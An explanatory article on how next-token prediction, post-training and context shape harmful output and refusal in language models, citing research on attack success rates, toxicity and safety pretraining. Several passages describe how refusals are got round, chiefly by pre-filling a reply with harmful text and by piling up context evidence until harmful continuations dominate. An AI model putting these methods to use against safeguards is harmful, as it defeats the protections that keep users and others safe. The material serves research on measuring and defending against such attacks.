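# How next-token prediction and context shape harmful output and refusal in language models

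## Next-token prediction, context and refusal

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner. A refusal is a reply that declines all of a request or only the part that would cause harm. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces a recipe or a harmful answer, by predicting one small piece at a time from the text that comes before it. The text before the reply therefore partly determines whether the reply is harmful.

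### One token at a time

Tokens are words or parts of words. Developers first build a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and then train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces this idea, which is far older than neural networks, to the mathematician Andrey Markov and then to Claude Shannon, who treated single characters as tokens and used a look-up table of how often each one followed the few before it. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given "The capital of Germany is" should assign "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still.

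The conditioning context is all the text before the token the model is predicting. In a chat, it includes the system instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any part of the current reply it has already written.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define a language model as a function that takes a string and a token and returns the probability that the token comes next. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

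p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation: any distribution over texts breaks up this way.

Given the context "She put the kettle", a model might assign "on" a probability of 0.6. It might then assign "the" a probability of 0.5 after "on", and "stove" a probability of 0.9 after "on the". The probability that the text continues with "on the stove" would then be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

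Training uses the logarithm of the same quantity. For each text in the training data the model incurs a loss of

−Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

In the kettle example, with natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.51, 0.69 and 0.11. They add up to 1.31, which is −log 0.27. A token that the model assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over a very large body of text.

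A model lowers this loss by matching how each kind of text in its training data continues, whether that text is an extremist pamphlet or a cookery column. The loss does not measure truth or harm. Cao and Vempala proved that minimising the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size produces a model whose next *k* tokens no checking program of limited size can reliably tell from the real continuation of the same opening. Their proof concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and assumes that training reaches the minimum. The result is therefore better read as an account of what the loss rewards than as a guarantee about any product.

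The model writes text in a loop, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes step by step. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the program picks one and appends it to the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer context. The program can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values concentrate the draw on the most likely tokens, and high values spread it more evenly.

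So the model conditions on its own words, and each token it chooses shifts every later probability. If the draw after "on" had produced "and" instead of "the", the probability of "stove" would have dropped from 0.9 to almost nothing, and a different sentence would have followed. In the formula, a token the model chose counts the same as a token somebody else typed.

### From base model to assistant

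A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a large body of text. It continues a prompt, but doesn't always answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" An assistant answers that the capital is Paris, while a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question about Italy, because lists of quiz questions follow that pattern.

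Post-training, which comes after the base model is complete, makes the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly released training data, describes three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good replies. It uses the loss above, but Lambert explains that developers leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so the model conditions on the request but learns to predict only the reply. For a harmful request *x* whose target reply is a refusal with tokens r₁, r₂, …, the loss is −Σ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, r₁, …, rₜ). Lowering it makes that refusal more probable after that request.

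Preference optimisation works from comparisons: two replies to one request, one marked as better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score replies as people would, and then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss for the case where the better reply is a refusal *r* and the worse one a harmful reply *h*:

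−log σ( β [ log( p(r | x) / p₀(r | x) ) − log( p(h | x) / p₀(h | x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the harmful reply less probable, relative to p₀. The probability of each reply is again a product of next-token probabilities, so training on comparisons of whole replies also changes the probabilities of single tokens.

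In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model. In the variant *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, it comes from a fixed rule that checks the answer, which is possible for arithmetic, for example.

Safety data makes up a modest part of the training mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the Olmo 3 mix, which has 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. Two of its safety datasets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, supply about 60,000 of the examples and 14,000 of the pairs. WildChat, a dataset of general chat, supplies about 302,000 examples and 30,000 pairs.

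The effect on harmful output is still large. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at each stage and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label the answers. On the SORRY-Bench requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The Instruct version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of post-training. On a second set of requests, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. Most of the drop had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation raised the rate. The 61% of base-model answers on SORRY-Bench that were not labelled unsafe were not necessarily refusals, because a base model may fail to help simply by generating more questions instead of an answer.

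Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Templates usually include a third role, the system, for the developer's standing instructions. The template turns the whole conversation into one sequence ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts what comes next. Since every training conversation has this layout, the model learns that helpful answers, and sometimes refusals, follow that marker. The template is the main explicit sign of who wrote what, but the user's words and the model's own words are still in the same sequence.

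### Refusal as a probability

There are many ways to refuse. A model can apologise, cite a policy, explain the danger or offer something safer. Each of these replies has a probability given the context, and the probability of refusal is their sum:

P(refusal | context) = Σ p(reply | context), over all replies that count as refusals

If the probabilities of all the possible refusals of a request add up to 0.9, about one in ten randomly sampled responses will not be a refusal. The same model can therefore refuse a request on one attempt and not on another, without having changed at all.

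Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by giving 876 harmful requests to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each request was run twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Refusals made up between 78.5% and 92.5% of replies, depending on the model, but for 18 to 28% of requests the label changed at least once in the twenty runs. At temperature 1.0, changing only the seed changed the label for 13 to 24% of requests.

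Some of this instability comes from how the replies were labelled. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but 5 to 12% of requests still flipped, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text flipped most often, while the models were almost perfectly consistent on self-harm. These results suggest that the probability of refusal is close to 1 for most plainly harmful requests and somewhere in the middle for a minority.

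### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of harmful output usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge marks the model's output as harmful. The attack may be a jailbreak, which is a change to the context or the system's settings meant to get round a refusal. Some tests use no jailbreak and send the requests unchanged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates when they shouldn't, because the rates depend on several things besides the model.

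The judge is one. It may be a person, a search for stock phrases or, most often now, another language model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true share of harmful outputs, the expected result is

measured rate = (share of harmful outputs caught) × α + (share of harmless outputs wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of outputs from each. The measured failure rates can still be 60% and 46%. The first results if the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, and the second if it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. Real judges do differ. The two that Larsen compared agreed on 89.1% of replies.

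The choice of requests matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a widely cited comparison of jailbreaks and found some that a model could reasonably answer, such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering acceptable requests raises a model's "attack success rate" even though the model has done nothing wrong. Small sets of requests also add statistical noise, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the warning that they give wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. For example, ten harmful outputs from 100 requests are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%.

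Because refusal is probabilistic, the result of a test depends on how many replies the tester samples and on what counts as success. If one reply is harmful with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent replies is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of samples per request in one published study, that probability is 98%. The same study compared its figure with a rival method's rate from a single reply per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the set-up on Llama 2 chat models, the single-reply rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

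The measure is still useful for detecting large differences. A sixty-point gap between two conditions is hard to explain away when the model, judge and requests are the same, though a five-point gap between two papers may mean nothing. The results also depend on which models are tested. Most controlled experiments use small models with public weights, because researchers can read their probabilities and change their training, and such models tend to fail more often than the big commercial ones. On plain requests, Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates of 2.5 to 5.5% for three commercial systems and 5.7 to 21.8% for small open chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

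### The same signs in different places

A sign of harm is anything in the context that suggests harmful content or a harmful purpose. A sign of harm in the user's request tends to trigger a refusal. Larsen found that models treated requests with words such as "bomb" or "hack" somewhat more consistently than others, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and the analysis was exploratory. Post-training on harmful requests paired with refusals would be expected to produce this tendency to refuse, and models do internally represent whether a request is harmful.

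Signs of harm in the model's own reply can instead make it less likely to refuse, even though they add to the evidence of harm in the context. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no added protection. The attack success rate was 4.2% on direct harmful requests. It was between 68.5% and 81.5% when the reply already began with harmful text supplied by the testers, depending on the length of that text. The two conditions used different sets of requests, so the exact difference means little, but the different requests are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

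A sign of harm raises the chance of refusal in one position in the context and the chance of a harmful continuation (harmful text that extends the text before it) in another. The formula for next-token prediction allows for this but does not explain it, because it makes the reply depend on the whole context without specifying whether a given part makes refusal or a harmful continuation more likely. A base model's training favours a harmful continuation. Post-training favours refusal, but mainly through the first few tokens of a reply. Earlier turns of a conversation fall between these two cases because they contain both the user's words and the model's past replies in one sequence.

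## Why harmful text tends to be continued with harmful text

A base model continues hostile text with more hostile text because its training data usually does the same, and the loss rewards the likely continuation whatever its merit. Suppose 100 training texts begin with the same hostile sentence, and 60 of them go on in the same tone while 40 calm down. If these are the only two ways to go on, a model that gives the hostile continuation a probability of *q* has an average loss of

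−[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)]

The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the hostile continuation a probability of q = 0.6. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the average loss would be 1.42, more than twice as much, and further training would raise the probability towards 0.6.

Real openings rarely recur word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. It can use any feature that improves its predictions, including vocabulary, topic, punctuation and hints about who is writing. Tone should help a good deal, since an angry forum post seldom changes tone halfway through. But this is a claim about the data, and researchers found it surprisingly hard to confirm.

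### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Most measurements of this tendency concern toxicity, because a classifier can score it easily. The usual classifier is Perspective API, which Google developed to help moderate online comments. A toxic comment is defined as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and can be read as the probability that a comment is toxic.

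In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the set of openings that most later studies reuse. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each one for toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the opening, about 12 tokens long on average, and keeping the second to show how a human writer had continued it. Around 22,000 openings scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic in the test.

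Five models that predate chat assistants, including GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of every opening. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the others. The other four models ranged from 82% to 90% for toxic openings and from 44% to 60% for the rest. The chance that any single continuation is toxic is lower, but it can't be calculated from these figures alone. If all openings in each group carried the same risk on every attempt, that chance would be about 8% for toxic openings and 3% for the rest. Openings surely differ in risk, so the true averages would be higher.

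Even with no opening text, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 attempts. Some harmless-looking openings led all five models to produce highly toxic text. These openings often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of". The model predicts what is likely to come next, which can be toxic even when the opening words are harmless.

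Gehman and colleagues found a very slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity of the two halves of the human-written sentences, with toxicity usually confined to one half. The correlation should be positive if hostile openings lead to hostile endings in ordinary writing. However, much of this result probably comes from how they chose the sentences. A sentence could reach the top of the toxicity scale through either half, so the set contains many mild openings with toxic endings. *GLaM* (2021), the report on a large Google model evaluated on a version of the same test, cites this sampling to explain why human endings were so toxic after mild openings.

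Unlike the human writers' continuations, the model's continuations in *GLaM* closely followed the openings in toxicity. *GLaM* connects this with the common observation that large models are sometimes influenced too strongly by their prompts. The model may be matching how hostile text really continues, or it may be keeping to the prompt's tone more closely than human writers do. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a natural sample of hostile openings with their real continuations. RealToxicityPrompts can't provide that because its sampling distorts the human baseline.

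The classifier adds some error too. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement, they agreed with it on 88 of 100 human-written documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or is in African American English.

### Do chat models still do it?

Post-training weakens the tendency without removing it. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured it in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two instruction-following models that accept images as well as text. They used ordinary images and left the models' weights unchanged. They put openings from RealToxicityPrompts at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

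The researchers sorted the openings into ten bands by toxicity score, collected 100 continuations per band, and ran three harm detectors on them. Almost none of the continuations were harmful in the lowest band (0 to 0.1), compared with about 20% in the highest (0.9 to 1.0).

This correlation is across different sentences, so it can't show that the hostile wording itself was responsible. Toxic openings also differ from mild ones in topic, and a sentence about a beating may continue violently because of what it describes, even if it contains no insult. A stronger test would compare each opening with a version that keeps the subject and drops the abuse. The sample is also small, and 20 harmful continuations out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%. Without the base versions of the same models for comparison, the result can't show how far post-training had already reduced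 the rate. It is also unclear whether any of the other 80% were refusals rather than just bland text.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, did compare base models with their chat versions. They gave toxic and non-toxic openings to seven models and scored the output with Perspective. Two of the models came in both versions:

| Model | "Toxicity probability", toxic openings | "Toxicity probability", non-toxic openings |
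|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but they also give the expected maximum score for the base Llama on toxic openings as 0.84, and an average can't be higher than a maximum. The figures look more like the measure in RealToxicityPrompts, the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation among several. Under either reading, both chat versions were less toxic than their base models but still far more toxic after toxic openings than after mild ones.

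Post-training cut the Llama figure by 87% for mild openings but only 36% for toxic ones, though part of that difference may be an artefact. If the figures do come from repeated attempts, a model that is toxic on one attempt in six and a model that is toxic on every attempt both score near 100%, so a large improvement per attempt can look small.

Zhang and colleagues also read a selection of the most toxic outputs by hand. The outputs usually repeated the kind of toxicity in the opening, such as profanity or sexual language, but their severity followed no clear pattern. Because the selection included only outputs that scored 0.7 or more for toxicity, it illustrates this repetition but can't show how common it is.

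Chat models gave similar results on another set of test prompts, ToxiGen, which consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using any slurs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used it to stress-test four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and counted between 33.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 39.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their outputs as toxic.

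These studies measure tone, which is only part of harm. Polite instructions for defrauding someone would get a low toxicity score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that as a Llama model went through more rounds of training on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, it fulfilled more harmful requests, but the average toxicity of its answers to hate-speech requests changed much less. The requests in standard tests of harmful compliance also rarely contain openly toxic language. The toxicity studies are best read as a convenient example of a more general tendency, and the size of the effect may well differ for other kinds of harm.

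### Changing the training data

If the tendency comes from the training data, changing the data should change it. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep out offensive sources. The figure was 2.1% in an open copy of that corpus. At least 3% of the open copy came from links posted in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

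They then trained one copy of GPT-2 further on only non-toxic documents and another on only toxic ones, drawn from a pool of about 150,000. Before this training, 88% of toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. That share fell to 59% after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 96% after training on toxic ones. For non-toxic openings, it fell from 48% to 23% with the non-toxic documents and rose to 77% with the toxic ones. With no opening, it fell from 33% to 9% and rose to 93%, respectively.

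This controlled change to the data moved the result a long way in both directions. Even after the cleaner training, however, toxic openings were still more than twice as likely as others to get a toxic continuation. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the effect. Blocking GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords only lowered the rate for toxic openings from 88% to 81%.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on different mixes of data. They kept the amount of filtered web text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice. The base models became more toxic as the share rose, at least up to 20%.

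The main method for making the models less toxic was activation steering. A network represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. Steering shifts the activations along that direction while the model generates text. Surprisingly, with steering, the models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than the one trained on none, and toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data.

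| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
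| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The two middle columns give toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which the last column measures. Strong steering worsened the 4chan model's predictions more (3.23) than the clean model's (2.88), so it is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) with strong steering of the clean model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts.

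The benefit also depended on the method. With direct preference optimisation, including 10% 4chan data lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.67 to 13.02. With supervised fine-tuning, the score fell only from 28.00 to 25.78. Li and colleagues also tested an automated attack on the strongly steered models, using 200 harmful prompts. It succeeded on 46% of the prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the model trained with 4chan data, a difference that could be due to chance.

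Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. A network has to store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept *i* as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each *v* is the direction for a concept, scaled to length 1. A value near 1 means that pushing along one direction also pushes along another, so suppressing toxicity would disturb something unrelated. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the others did, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added data for them.

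In Olmo-1B itself, simple classifiers picked out toxic text from the activations more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was concentrated in the parts of the network where the classifiers were most accurate, which are the parts that steering uses. This fits the explanation, although a one-point difference seems small given how large the effects on steering were.

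### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

The ordinary loss ties two abilities together. Each hostile word in the training data is something for the model to predict, and then becomes context for predicting the next word. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated these roles with a method they call SLUNG. A classifier first labels each token as high-risk (l = 1) or low-risk (l = 0). The loss for a text is then

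−Σ [ lᵢ f(xᵢ | earlier tokens) + (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

The model trains on low-risk tokens as usual. For high-risk tokens, the researchers tried two versions of *f*. In the first, f = 0, so the model is neither rewarded for predicting the token nor penalised for failing to. In the second, f = log(1 − p), which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the context, and the model has to use them to predict the harmless words that follow.

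They tested this on the last 4 billion or so tokens of OLMo 1B's training, replacing some of the usual documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text that had failed a toxicity filter. The classifier rated only 34 million of those tokens as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. They ran each method three times.

Training on the Reddit text with the ordinary loss made the model significantly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than any of the others. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of that increase. They also made the model better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as measured by simple classifiers on its activations, and better than ordinary training on the same toxic text did. Adding only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit did not produce this improvement. The pattern held after instruction tuning.

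This experiment is the most informative of these about the mechanism, because the hostile words were in the context under both kinds of training and the main difference was whether the loss rewarded the model for predicting them. Reading hostile text therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model write it. When the loss doesn't reward predicting hostile tokens, the only continuations of hostile text it rewards are harmless, so the model may also be learning to follow hostile text with harmless text.

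The separation has drawbacks. In a companion experiment with invented authors, Wang and colleagues treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. With f = 0, the model produced a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% under ordinary training, but it also answered fewer questions fully correctly (20.8%, compared with 28.2%). The version with a penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, presumably because the penalty also affected the forum's general style. Wang and colleagues haven't tested SLUNG over a whole training run or against jailbreaks.

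### Marking and rewriting harmful passages

A different approach lets the model predict harmful text but labels it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for risk from 0 to 5. They inserted a warning token at random positions in the unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, but never in safe text.

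The model learns to predict the warning token as it does any other token, so it gives the token a higher probability where the text is harmful. That probability can therefore be used to detect harm. In a procedure Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam, a program keeps several candidate continuations while the model writes and checks how probable the warning token would be as the next token in each. It discards the half where the warning token is most probable, then picks the most likely continuation from the rest.

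They also used another language model to rewrite passages of moderate risk, adding context and an explanation of the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and turned many of these conversations into short educational texts about why the request was wrong. On a test that gives base models the beginning of a harmful text to complete, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a model with standard training and 11% of the time against one with the safety measures.

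After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models did well and the differences nearly vanished. They came back when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The attack success rate then depended heavily on the original training data:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
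| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same plus the warning token | about 8% |

When the warning token appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was around 30%. The association between the token and harmful text evidently has to form early to survive later training.

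In the second row, the model trained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on everything, the opposite of what simple filtering is meant to achieve. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposure, since a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but a five-point difference between two models is thin evidence, and the safest text differs from the raw text in other ways, such as its narrower subject matter. The larger drops in compliance further down the table are more convincing. They come from adding text in which a harmful subject is followed by something harmless.

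### When in training to intervene

*Safety Pretraining* applied its measures from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested whether that was the best time. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. For three models, they added the rewritten passages, refusals and warning tokens after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only safe text before that point. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

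With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the new material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when they were trained only on safe text. After the further training on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best both before and after the mathematics training. That makes sense, because SafeBeam relies on a well-calibrated link between the warning token and harmful text, and starting at 0% gives the model the most training on that link. Simple classifiers on the activations also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the material was introduced early.

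Safety didn't reduce ability much. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% for the model with the earliest start and 36.1% for the model that only saw safe text.

It is unclear why a delay should help under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model with a stable grasp of language can absorb the safety material more deeply, while one trained on it too soon may learn shallow rules. But a later start also means fewer tokens of safety material and a longer period of training on safe text, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of timing. They point out that the results don't simply follow the amount of safety material, which suggests that this amount alone doesn't explain the benefit. The best starting point could easily differ with another model or data mix.

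The study only partly supports the warning about filtering. It shows that adding rewritten passages and refusals works better than training on safe text alone. But it includes no model trained on raw web text, so it doesn't repeat the comparison in which safe-only training did worse than no filtering.

### Should developers filter harmful text out?

In these experiments, training on more toxic text under the ordinary loss repeatedly made base models more toxic. This is a strong reason to filter out such text for anyone who uses a base model directly, or who worries that others will remove the post-training from a model with public weights. But even after further training on non-toxic documents, GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 59% of toxic openings. The later training may not have undone all the effects of the original training, and a model can in any case form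 an insult from ordinary words.

The case against filtering is that a model has to know harmful text to recognise it, and that refusal and steering depend on this recognition. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found, with different data and methods, that exposure to toxic text improved recognition. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The advantage that Li and colleagues found was large for some treatments, small for supervised fine-tuning, and absent in one of the comparisons at equal cost. Gehman and colleagues raise a separate social concern, that filtering by scores from Perspective, an automatic classifier, could remove text by African American authors and leave models worse at handling it.

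Much of the disagreement is about what happens after pretraining. A developer who plans to release the base model unmodified has good reason to filter, while one who plans to steer it or train it on preferences may do better to keep some of the harmful text. Masking the loss, adding warning tokens and rewriting passages all keep harmful subjects in the training data but change what the model learns to do with them. These methods have produced the strongest results, and on present evidence they look more promising than either filtering out harmful text or including it unchanged.

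The argument from recognition also fits some harms better than others. A model probably has to have read some abuse to recognise it, but it hardly needs the details of making a nerve agent to recognise a request for one, as long as it knows what nerve agents are and why people want them. Filtering out those details could remove something the model can't easily reconstruct, whereas it could easily reconstruct insults. Li's and Wang's experiments on harmful text measured toxicity, so they provide little evidence about this kind of filtering.

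The percentages are also hard to apply to a large commercial model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best share of 4chan data was 10%, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a toxic share of just 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens. After fairly strict filtering, a large corpus could therefore still contain plenty of hostile text if the absolute amount matters, but very little if the share does. Li and colleagues added 4chan data to a fixed amount of clean text, so the amount and the share rose together, and their results fit either possibility.

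## How a model infers the kind of text and speaker from context

The same base model continues both recipes and rants in the appropriate style, so it must use the opening words to infer what kind of text it has been given. Many researchers describe this as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities based on evidence. In their account, the model behaves like a weighted mixture of text sources, and the context changes the weights.

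### Posterior odds

Let *c* stand for a source, which could be a genre, a forum or one particular writer. With *x* for the context and *y* for whatever comes next, the mixture is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) × p(c | x), over all sources c

The first factor describes how that source would continue the text, and the second is the source's weight given the context so far. If the account is right, the model learns the sources in pretraining, without being given a list of them, because text is easier to predict when its source is known.

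Suppose there are only two sources, a harmful one *c* and an ordinary one *c′*. Bayes' theorem gives the weight of the harmful source as p(x | c) × p(c) / p(x), and the weight of the ordinary one in the same way. Dividing the first by the second removes p(x):

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [ p(c) / p(c′) ] × [ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ]

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right, the prior odds describe how common the harmful source is before any context arrives, and the likelihood ratio describes how much more probable this context is if it came from the harmful source. When the context consists of several pieces, each piece contributes a ratio of its own:

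posterior odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where rᵢ = p(xᵢ | c, earlier pieces) / p(xᵢ | c′, earlier pieces). A piece that both sources would produce equally often has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

In an invented example, the prior odds of the harmful source are 1 to 1,000,000, and each piece of evidence doubles them. After 10 pieces, the odds are about 1 to 1,000. After 20, they are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million. If post-training makes the prior odds a thousand times lower, or 1 to 1,000,000,000, reaching even odds takes about 10 more pieces, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

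| Pieces of evidence | Probability of the harmful source, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 | The same, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 35 | over 99.99% | 97% |

Both columns follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted by ten pieces. Most of the change happens within about ten pieces, so a model that looked nearly safe when tested with 15 pieces would look unsafe with 25.

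Post-training could also change the ratios. With the original prior odds and a ratio of 1.5 per piece instead of 2, reaching even odds would take 34 pieces. With a ratio of 1, no number of pieces would be enough. Lowering the prior only increases the number of pieces needed, so it matters which of the two post-training changes. The Behavior Expectation Bounds theorem, a formal result about what prompts can make a model do, starts from a similar mixture.

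### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this arithmetic into a formula they could test. In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. For one behaviour and one alternative, their law gives the probability of the next example of the behaviour after *n* examples:

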